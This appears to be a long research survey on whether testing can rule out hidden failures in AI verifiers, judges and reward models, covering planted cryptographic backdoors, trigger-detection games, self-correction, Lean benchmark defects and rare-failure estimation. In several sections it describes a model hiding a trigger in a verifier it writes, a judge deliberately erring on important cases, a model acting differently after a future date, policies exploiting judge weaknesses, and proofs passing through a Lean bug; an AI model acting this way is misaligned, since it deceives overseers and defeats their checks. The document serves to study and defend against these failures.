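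The theorem on white-box detection applies to one training algorithm, Random Fourier Features, which trains an output layer on top of a layer of random cosine units. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, this algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor for any data distribution. A dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor by running the prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network of another type under a different assumption. They regard the construction as a proof of concept because developers usually go on to train the random layers as well. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on lattice problems being hard, and an efficient way of solving them would make the theorem's assumption false.

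An evaluator can fail to find a bad input or fail to detect that someone has altered the verifier, and neither failure implies the other. In the hash example, nobody can find a bad input, but a programmer who reads the code will see an unexplained comparison with y and can delete it. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise did not try to hide the non-replicable backdoor from someone who reads the code. With the Random Fourier Features backdoor, an evaluator can't detect the tampering by reading the weights, yet bad inputs may still be easy to find, because even an honestly trained network may have many.

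White-box undetectability makes bad inputs hard to find only if honest training would have produced none. Suppose someone invented a training algorithm whose classifiers had no adversarial examples (small changes to an input that flip the verdict). Finding one would prove tampering, so an undetectable backdoor would have to make them all hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if such an algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the perfectly robust one.

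Training a model a little further may not remove a backdoor that the client has not detected. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer and at a similar size, so that it computes the same function but further gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. If the correct verdict and the input distribution both vary smoothly, the client can instead average the classifier's output over random noise around each input. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can choose a larger trigger.

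### A failure that only the deployer can trigger

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f to make failures rare in testing and common in use, which random placement could not do. Such a function is easy to invert for anyone who holds a secret, called the trapdoor, and hard for everyone else. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings (x, z), and the model under test fails when f(z) = x. The evaluator's test distribution draws x and z independently, so a test input triggers the failure with probability ε = 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, whoever supplies the inputs uses the trapdoor to compute a matching z for each x, so every input triggers the failure. With n = 128, even a billion random tests leave the passive bound at almost exactly L/4, where L is the loss from a failure.

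The result holds only if the evaluator cannot compute f. Otherwise they could choose any z, compute x = f(z) and submit the pair. Srivastava has in mind a trigger check embedded in a model's weights, where the evaluator cannot run it separately. This makes the result weaker than the non-replicable backdoor, which stays hidden from search even when the evaluator has the code.

The proof needs more than one-wayness. Textbook RSA, a standard trapdoor candidate, maps the input 1 to the output 1 under every key, so an evaluator could trigger the failure in that version by submitting (1, 1). Adding a secret random shift to f prevents this. But an evaluator who sees only verdicts would then need on the order of 2ⁿ queries, as with the stored password, whether or not one-way functions exist.

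### Errors that nobody can recognise

Everything so far assumes that a wrongly accepted input is easy to recognise once someone has it. Suppose instead that a judge grades programs and accepts one that meets its specification on every input except a preimage of y. An evaluator could draw this program in a random sample, run it for a week and find no fault, although someone who knew the preimage could demonstrate the bug in a second. For evaluators who don't know the preimage, a sample with no detected failures sets no limit on ε, because their labels could miss every failure.

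This kind of failure goes unnoticed because of how it is labeled, no matter how common it is. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a version in debate, a training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need exponential time to find. The judge may see the whole argument and still be unable to tell that it is wrong.

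Human labels can also be systematically wrong. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so a second panel may repeat the first panel's mistakes. One proposal from the alignment team starts by assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. A debate protocol would then work out whether errors on some such set of questions could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so. This still requires an assumption about how often people are wrong, but not about which questions they get wrong.

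In the extreme case, no program can compute the ground truth. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a verifier that decides whether an AI agent should adopt a proposed change to its own code. An agent counts as good if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input. The current agent outputs 0, so a candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that runs the verifier on itself, then outputs 0 if the verifier accepts it and 1 if the verifier rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Every verifier that always reaches a verdict must therefore make some error, even if it uses randomness.

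The theorem shows that no verifier can accept every improvement and reject every other change. A verifier can still avoid accepting anything bad by rejecting every change. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result on what programs can decide about other programs. Guarantees are possible if the verifier only has to judge a finite list of proposals by their behaviour within a fixed number of steps. But those guarantees apply only to the score measured within these limits, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of accepted changes in which that score rises with every change while the true score falls.

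If P = NP, it would be easier to find the error in the program that misbehaves on one preimage, because the preimage is a short proof of that error. Finding errors that have no short proof would not get easier, and an uncomputable ground truth would remain uncomputable.

### When a policy can reach what the evaluator cannot

Hidden failures can exist without doing any harm. Suppose an evaluator can recognise errors and has the same computing power, access and information as the policy being trained against the verifier. If that training would produce a wrongly accepted output with noticeable probability, the evaluator could run the same training, look through the outputs and find one. So when errors are recognisable, a failure hidden from the evaluator matters in training only if the policy has an advantage in computing power, access or information.

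A training run can find failures that an evaluator misses because it has more compute. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any response whose comment has a hash beginning with 30 zero bits, which happens for about one comment in a billion. An evaluator who can call the verifier a million times will almost certainly find no such comment, while a training run that tries ten billion different comments would find about nine on average. The theory of one-way functions doesn't capture this difference, because both searches count as feasible.

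A policy may also get better at searching without searching longer. Work with unreleased models revealed the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, which had always been present in the mathematics. An evaluator who tests a verifier with this year's models and finds no failures has learned little about what next year's policy will find.

Unequal access can have the same effect. An outside auditor may see only a verifier's verdicts, while a coding agent can open the verifier's files on the machine where it works. The agent could find a password stored in those files within seconds, but the auditor would never find it. Access can also favour the evaluator. In the 30-zero example, anyone who could read the code could hash strings directly, without running the verifier, and find a working comment within minutes.

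The last advantage is a secret, the only one that works against a properly constructed backdoor. Someone has to give the policy the key or put triggered inputs where the policy will encounter them. In the Random Fourier Features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, adding the key to an input activates the backdoor, so one leaked example can be enough to trigger the failure anywhere. With their non-replicable backdoor, a policy could reuse triggered inputs it had seen but could not make new ones. In Srivastava's construction, the deployment environment holds the secret, so the failures occur even if the policy does nothing.

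The secret might also come from a model, since developers increasingly have models write code, which can include verifiers. A model that hid a trigger in a verifier would have the key, and a later copy of the model could use it if the key survived somewhere both could read. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, but the model would need a reason to do it.

When the evaluator can't recognise the errors, the policy needs no such advantage. An evaluator who repeated the policy's training run would obtain the wrongly accepted outputs but would pass them too. An ordinary policy can therefore learn to make these errors simply because the verifier rewards them.

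### Failures that nobody planted

Every construction above has a designer. Whether ordinary training produces hidden failure sets by itself is a matter of dispute.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes how a model might have a failure that testing misses. A model trained to predict well into the future might form an internal estimate of the current year, behave normally while the estimate is below 2032, and act differently afterwards. To expose this by testing, an evaluator would have to convince the model that 2032 had arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice that the rest of the news did not fit. Testing could similarly miss the failures of a judge that graded strictly only when its inputs looked like a test.

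This trigger is hard to produce during testing because the evaluator cannot convincingly fake future events, but unlike a hash-based trigger, it will appear on its own as time passes. Information that the evaluator lacked will then be available in the world, much as it is available to the deployer in Srivastava's construction. Hilton is more hopeful about white-box methods, which might reveal the branch inside the model without anyone finding an input that activates it.

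There are reasons to doubt that training would produce failures as hard to find as a preimage. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast planted triggers, which need a key, with naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone can potentially exploit. Circuit size may be another obstacle. UK AISI notes that most encryption requires large circuits. It lists as an open problem whether backdoors would still be hard to detect in a model whose top-level logic is a small circuit that calls on learned heuristics.

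A set of hidden failures that nobody planted could exist without one-way functions. In Pessiland, a hypothetical world where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, training might produce verifiers with hard-to-find failures, even though nobody could produce such a verifier along with a known failure. Because no key would exist, a policy could reach these failures only through more compute, better access or help from its surroundings.

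Part of the dispute is whether good behaviour always has an explanation. If it does, an evaluator could look for the reason a verifier never fails instead of searching for failures. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a mathematical conjecture, inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

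The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. We would expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so, and the chance that none did would be roughly e to the power −2ⁿ, which is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. A circuit with property P therefore presumably has it because of some structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the n zeros at the end of an input into n ones.

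According to the conjecture, some polynomial-time checker can confirm such reasons when given a circuit and a short string of advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The center abandoned an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because it was too easy, since a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs without needing advice. The final version uses a property that sampling cannot confirm, because each random trial has only about one chance in 2ⁿ of showing that a typical circuit lacks it.

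Nobody has proved the conjecture. If the 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The center reports that some researchers share its intuition and others do not. A refutation would lead it to consider changing its research direction, because the conjecture supports its belief that neural networks' behaviour has an explanation. Neyman, who works there, says that small circuits built to have the property in one suggested way have an obvious structure that explains it. This is mild support, since small circuits have little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

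A proof of the conjecture would show that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. The checker may also accept circuits that do have a bad input. The center gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without visible structure. About 37% of such circuits have property P, so the checker has to treat the untouched bits as a good enough reason, even though the other 63% have a bad input. In the same way, the checker could accept an otherwise well-explained verifier to which a saboteur had added one secret exception. The conjecture is about whether good behaviour can be an accident, so it does not address deliberately planted failures.

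### Failures that a model chooses

Even when no person has planted a failure set, a sufficiently capable model might control where its own failures fall. UK AISI raises this possibility about its own plan for safety guarantees, which would use learning theory to show that a trained system gives correct answers with probability 1 − ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed according to the data, an assumption that could fail if the model controlled them.

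Such a theorem limits how often failures occur under the data distribution, but not where they occur. Reading a small ε as a small risk assumes that failures occur at random. Suppose a judge gives a million verdicts with ε at 0.1%, and 100 of those verdicts decide something important. If its 1,000 errors fall at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one important verdict is wrong. A judge that chose which verdicts to get wrong could get all 100 wrong and make the other 900 errors elsewhere, with the same measured error rate.

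Such a judge would have access to its own trigger, which is the information that makes a failure set dangerous. Training might not remove the trigger, since it corrects only the errors that appear during training. The judge would still need a way to recognise important cases, and an evaluator who could imitate those cases would see the errors. UK AISI presents the argument as a worst case and does not claim that any current model does this.

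UK AISI considers averaging over many outputs as one precaution, so that no single answer decides the result. This would reduce the effect of random errors, but it would help less against a judge that recognised an important case every time, because its answers on that case could all be wrong.

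## Assumptions under which testing is enough

Evaluators can get guarantees about untested inputs if they know something about the verifier in advance, such as that it follows one of a limited number of rules or that its correct answers satisfy a particular equation. Several theorems use such knowledge to rule out hidden failures or make them harmless. The theorems' practical value depends on whether real verifiers meet their assumptions.

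### Learning a verifier from labelled solutions

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples a learner needs to find a good verifier for step-by-step reasoning. A solution is a problem followed by up to T steps. The verifier reads the steps in order and answers yes or no to each, and its first no marks the first faulty step. The learner has a class H of candidate verifiers, and the paper assumes that one of them is always right.

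A "simple verifier" only has to be accurate on average. The training solutions come from a fixed distribution, and their labels mark the first faulty step, if there is one. The learner picks any candidate verifier that agrees with all the labels. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same formula as for a clean sample. Since there are |H| candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate agrees with all the labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. About (ln|H| + ln(1/η))/ε examples bring this chance below a chosen level η.

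Suppose solutions use 20 kinds of step, each always valid or always invalid, and a candidate verifier is a list of the kinds it allows. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such lists. By the formula, 1,686 labelled solutions are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. With a trillion candidates, the number rises only to about 3,060.

A simple verifier can still have a failure that a policy will exploit. Suppose 0.1% of solutions in the sampled distribution contain an invalid step, dividing by an expression that may be zero. There is an 18.5% chance that none of the 1,686 sampled solutions contains this step, in which case the learner may choose a verifier that allows it. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate on the sampled distribution. But a policy whose steps keep getting rejected will back up and try others, and it may soon try the division. Balcan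 and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback can cause this change in distribution.

The paper therefore defines a trustable verifier as one that rejects every faulty solution to most problems, wherever the solution comes from. The problems must still come from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee holds however many times a policy retries. It also requires a finite set of possible steps and a "gold standard reasoner" that supplies correct solutions to the training problems.

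If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, it can make its own faulty examples by following a correct solution for some number of steps and then taking a step that no correct solution takes. Every faulty solution departs from the correct ones somewhere, so a candidate that rejects all these departures accepts no faulty solution to that problem. The formula for the number of training problems is the same as before, so a class of a million candidates again needs 1,686.

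The formula counts problems but omits the work each one requires. If a step is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible steps, far too many to check one by one. The guarantee also treats a solution as faulty if the gold standard reasoner would not produce it, even if its reasoning is valid. When each problem has one reference solution and there are few possible steps, a verifier that meets this guarantee could be used to solve the problems, by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one. Learning the verifier is then about as hard as learning to solve the problems.

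Most problems have many correct solutions, and a learner may see only one of them, chosen at random. For this case, Balcan and colleagues give a cautious method that accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. The right verifier is always among those candidates, so the method never accepts a faulty solution, though it may reject correct ones. For a million candidates, their general bound calls for about 727 million training solutions for 95% confidence of accepting at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems. The number of training solutions now grows in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of its logarithm.

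They also prove that some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. Their example divides all possible solutions to a single problem into |H| equal groups, exactly one of which is faulty. Each candidate rejects a different group and accepts the rest. After |H|/4 correct examples, at least three-quarters of the groups remain unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least a third of the unseen groups, so it has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty solution.

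The class of 20 kinds of step avoids this problem because the steps common to any two lists also form a list in the class. The cautious method then allows only the kinds of step that have appeared in a correct solution. About 17,000 examples are enough for the same guarantee, and the resulting verifier rejects the division because no correct solution contains it.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that members of the class can label those inputs in every possible combination of yes and no. For example, one class contains the checkers that accept a numerical answer if it lies within some tolerance of the reference. Depending on the tolerance, they can accept or reject any one inexact answer, but no tolerance accepts an answer that is off by 0.2 and rejects one that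 is off by 0.1. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many tolerances. For the lists of allowed steps it is 20, because the 20 one-step solutions can receive any combination of verdicts. The number of examples for a simple verifier grows in proportion to the VC dimension times log T.

Judges fit these assumptions poorly. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula for a simple verifier gives about 1.1 trillion labelled solutions for a 1% error rate. Large networks often learn from far fewer examples, but this theorem does not guarantee it. Nobody knows whether any setting of the weights would judge natural-language reasoning perfectly. The assumptions are more realistic for narrow logical problems, where a deterministic solver can supply the reference solution.

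### Correcting a program that is usually right

For some functions, an evaluator can tolerate a program's failures without finding the inputs that cause them. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) introduced self-testers, which estimate how often a program is wrong, and self-correctors, which use a mostly correct program to compute the right answer on any input.

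The simplest case is a linear function g, which satisfies g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all x and y. Multiplying by a fixed number modulo a prime is an example. Suppose a program f agrees with g except on a share ε of inputs, and a user wants g(x) for an x that may be one of the exceptions. The user picks a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r) instead of f(x). If the program is right on both inputs, the result is g(x + r) − g(r), which equals g(x).

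Taken separately, x + r and r are both uniformly random, whatever x is. Each is in the failure set with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. If ε is 0.1%, each calculation is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong at most about 12 times in a million. The proof in *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026), a set of MIT course notes, allows ε up to 1/8. Each calculation is then right with probability at least 3/4, and the user can make an error as unlikely as they want by repeating the calculation more times.

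This method protects against a planted trigger, as long as the program's answer to one query does not depend on the others. A saboteur could make the program fail on a single secret input x, and an attacker who knew x could request its answer. But the program would receive only x + r and r, which are almost never the trigger, so the failure would almost never affect the answer, even if it were impossible to find.

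The evaluator can check that ε is small without knowing any correct answers. The self-tester picks random x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). If this check fails with a probability p below 2/9, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction p of inputs. About 3,000 passes in a row would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the program agrees with a linear function on at least 99.9% of inputs.

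The limit of 2/9 comes from an example by Coppersmith. His function returns 0, 1 or −1 when the remainder of x divided by 3 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. It passes 7/9 of the checks, yet the closest linear function, which is zero everywhere, agrees with it on only 1/3 of inputs.

A program can also be close to the wrong linear function. For example, one that always returns zero passes every check. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes a second test for programs that compute remainders modulo R, which checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output, modulo R. The program that returns zero always fails it. For multiplication modulo R, the combined test reliably passes programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least one in 16. The corrector works for error rates up to one in 16, so it can repair any program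 that should pass.

Similar methods work for multiplying matrices and polynomials and for modular exponentiation. These functions are all randomly self-reducible, meaning a known rule computes f(x) from values of f at random points. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) notes that every such function has a self-corrector. It also presents Bitween, which searches for such rules by running a program on random values, fitting equations to the results and trying to prove them.

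For an AI judge, such a rule would have to compute the correct verdict on one essay from the verdicts on other, randomly chosen essays. Nobody knows such a rule, and there is little reason to expect one, because the quality of a thousand random essays does not determine the quality of the next.

An evaluator could instead ask the judge about several rewordings of the same essay, which should all get the same verdict. But rewordings aren't chosen at random from all essays, and a judge that misses a flaw in an argument will probably miss it in a paraphrase. Polling several judges has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Self-correction avoids this because fresh random numbers make its votes independent. A verifier could use self-correction for a large matrix multiplication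 in its calculations, but not to decide whether that multiplication answers the question.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

An evaluator who cannot find a trigger in advance might still recognise one when it appears. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

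1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

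The defender has the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs. A class of functions is ε-defendable with a given confidence if some detection method wins at least that often against every attacker.

The game depends on the trigger x* being drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could make f return 1 only at x*, then remove that exception and make f* return 1 only at some other random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special point and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

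The VC dimension d of the class almost completely determines how well a defender with unlimited computing time can do. The defender's best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε. It approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, which Christiano and colleagues write as ε = o(1/VC).

The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have returned on the input. A known algorithm predicts the value of a function in the class from m − 1 random examples, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender sets m to about 1/(5ε), so the chance that the examples include a point the attacker altered is at most about one in five. The defender then repeats the prediction with fresh examples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. With enough repetitions, the defender's probability of losing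 is at most about 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = 1/1,000,000, that is 0.15%.

When ε is about 1/d, the defender has no such advantage. The attacker can use d inputs that the class shatters, give them random labels and flip the label of the trigger. The labels look just as random after the flip, so the defender cannot tell whether one was flipped.

Having the input to examine helps a great deal with the faulty circuits that Wu and colleagues describe. Each circuit fails on one run of consecutive numbers, and a billion queries may not find that run. But functions that return 1 on a single run and 0 elsewhere have a VC dimension of only 2, because they can label two numbers in any way but cannot label three numbers 1, 0 and 1 in order. If the original circuit never fails and the attacker adds a run that contains the trigger, the defender sees a 1 on the trigger, while almost every other input gives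 a 0.

Large models have much higher VC dimensions, which typically grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. If a judge's class has a VC dimension of a billion, the voting proof gives a guarantee only if ε is below about one in 15 billion. Random testing would need about 45 billion samples without a failure to rule out all larger failure sets.

Alarms would also be hard to act on. In the game, half the rounds contain a trigger. With d = 100 and ε = 1/1,000,000, the proof allows false alarms on up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If only one input in a million were a trigger, there could be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

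#### Defenders with limited computing time

The voting method takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions, which makes the defence efficient. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original.

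In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits. The altered circuit contains a damaged key that works on every input except x*, and a stored bit for x* that is the opposite of the original output. Nobody can efficiently compute the original output at x* from the damaged key, so the stored bit looks as random as the rest. The obfuscation hides the special case from anyone who reads the code. A defender with unlimited time would still win when inputs are long, because the two circuits differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

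The proof shows that an efficient guarantee requires assuming more about the judge than that it is a circuit of reasonable size. It may still be possible to defend useful judges, because their verdicts are not supposed to look random.

Decision trees of polynomial size are one such restricted class. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues show that, when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the bits checked along the path and raise an alarm if there are too many.

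To see why, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* questions in the altered one. The trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, and that share cannot exceed ε. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then *a* + *b* is at least 60, so at least one of the two paths has 30 or more questions. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input follows a path that long with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree. The defence needs no examples and takes no longer than running the tree once.

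Learning is therefore only one way to defend a class. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether any natural class can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits with few layers as a possible example.

Even for a class with a good defence, real failures may not meet the game's assumptions. A saboteur can choose a convenient trigger, and a policy in training finds inputs that earn high scores, such as the lone colon that fools some judges. Those inputs are not random draws from the test distribution. The defence also detects only changes to the original function, so it would miss mistakes the original judge already made.

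Other defences, such as the noise averaging that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, assume that the correct verdict changes smoothly with the input. Christiano and colleagues compare that method to randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying that small changes to an input cannot flip a classifier's verdict. The assumption fails for much of what verifiers check. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 can make an answer wrong, and replacing "<" with "≤" can break a program, so averaging over nearby inputs would blur the differences that the verifier must detect. Scores for writing style may vary more smoothly, but an input such as a lone colon is so far from an ordinary essay that averaging over its neighbours would not include one.

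### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A mathematical proof covers every input, so sampling is unnecessary. If a developer proves that a checker never accepts a wrong output, the checker cannot contain a secret trigger that makes it do so. But Warmbrand notes that a proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program and does not protect against faulty hardware.

Proof assistants such as Lean require a proof with each output instead. The policy receives a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof, and a program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is correct, it accepts only proofs of statements that follow from Lean's axioms, however much the policy searches. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*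 (2026) therefore checks this separately by having people compare the riskiest statements with the mathematics they are supposed to express.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. Automatic checks on 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 problems in total, produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the defect itself has a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so the totals are not error rates. The table shows one version of each benchmark.

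| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (full set) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Half of the 398 proven defects were uses of unsound axioms, all in ProverBench. If a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a solver can prove the theorem just by citing the axiom. Another 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other findings were warnings about Lean's arithmetic, in which 2/0 equals 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 also equals 0, so a formula can mean something different in Lean than on paper. Many of these warnings are harmless. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them, none of which was a confirmed problem.

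A badly written statement can make the whole system too strict or too lenient. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and tested two theorem-proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other two. By contrast, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős only because the formal version was weaker than the one he intended.

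The most lenient statements have contradictory assumptions, so any conclusion follows from them. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. The smaller numbers included zero, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the requirement.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the "apply?" command could make a proof appear to succeed when the kernel had not properly checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Proofs that use another command, "native_decide", depend on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluators use patched versions, restrict such commands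 and check which axioms each proof uses.

Some errors in statements are easy to detect automatically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. The project added the test after an earlier check missed contradictory assumptions in the formal statement of a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. That check had translated the statement back into ordinary mathematics and judged it faithful.

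Other errors require someone to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning, and evaluators often give that job to a language model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems from benchmarks with known errors, asking about six types of error in each. The model found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

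Adversarial search can also expose faulty statements. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), researchers used AI agents to formalise a proof that relied on published results. They then had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the published results. The agent found two faulty statements. One accurately formalised a published claim that was false, and the other did not match its source. The researchers fixed both, then proved published results in Lean one by one so they no longer had to assume them. They still checked the formal statements of their main results by hand.

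## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Most judges and reward models have no proof of correctness or algebraic rule for repairing their mistakes, so an evaluator has to estimate how often they fail. A million random draws will almost certainly find no failures, whether the failure rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Several methods try to tell such rates apart with far fewer draws. Tests of these methods have used language models and networks with random weights, not verifiers.

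### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws inputs from a proposal distribution q that favours suspected failures. To correct for this oversampling, each failure x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the test distribution and the proposal distribution. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

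Suppose near-empty responses, such as a lone colon, make up one in 100,000 outputs, and a judge wrongly accepts 30% of them, so this failure has a probability of three in a million. The evaluator samples from a proposal distribution that gives a near-empty response half the time and an ordinary output otherwise. Near-empty responses are then 50,000 times as common as under random sampling, so each gets a weight of 1/50,000. In 1,000 draws, about 500 responses are near-empty, and the judge wrongly accepts about 150 of them. The estimated failure probability is 150/(1,000 × 50,000), or three in a million, with a relative standard error of about 8%. Random sampling would need about 59 million draws to be as precise.

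Now suppose the judge also accepts any wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and one in 50,000 ordinary outputs is such an answer. The true failure rate is 23 in a million. But only about 500 of the draws are ordinary outputs, so there is a 99% chance that none of them is such an answer and the estimate stays near three in a million, which is far too low. In most of the remaining cases, a single hit with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.2%, nearly 90 times the true rate. The estimator is correct on average because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

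If the proposal never draws from some part of the failure set, the estimate is biased. An evaluator who suspected very long responses and sampled only those might find no failures, and would then report a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. A random sample with no failures at least puts an upper limit on the overall failure rate, whereas a failure-free sample of long responses gives no information about short ones. A cryptographically hidden failure would also produce a false zero, because any efficient proposal that reached it would be a feasible way to find it.

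### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token came independently from a fixed distribution, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target token.

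Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each of eight input distributions. They picked up to 256 targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The measured rates were rough at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion target would have appeared only about four times. Each method was limited to roughly 65,000 model calls, too few for random sampling to produce most targets even once.

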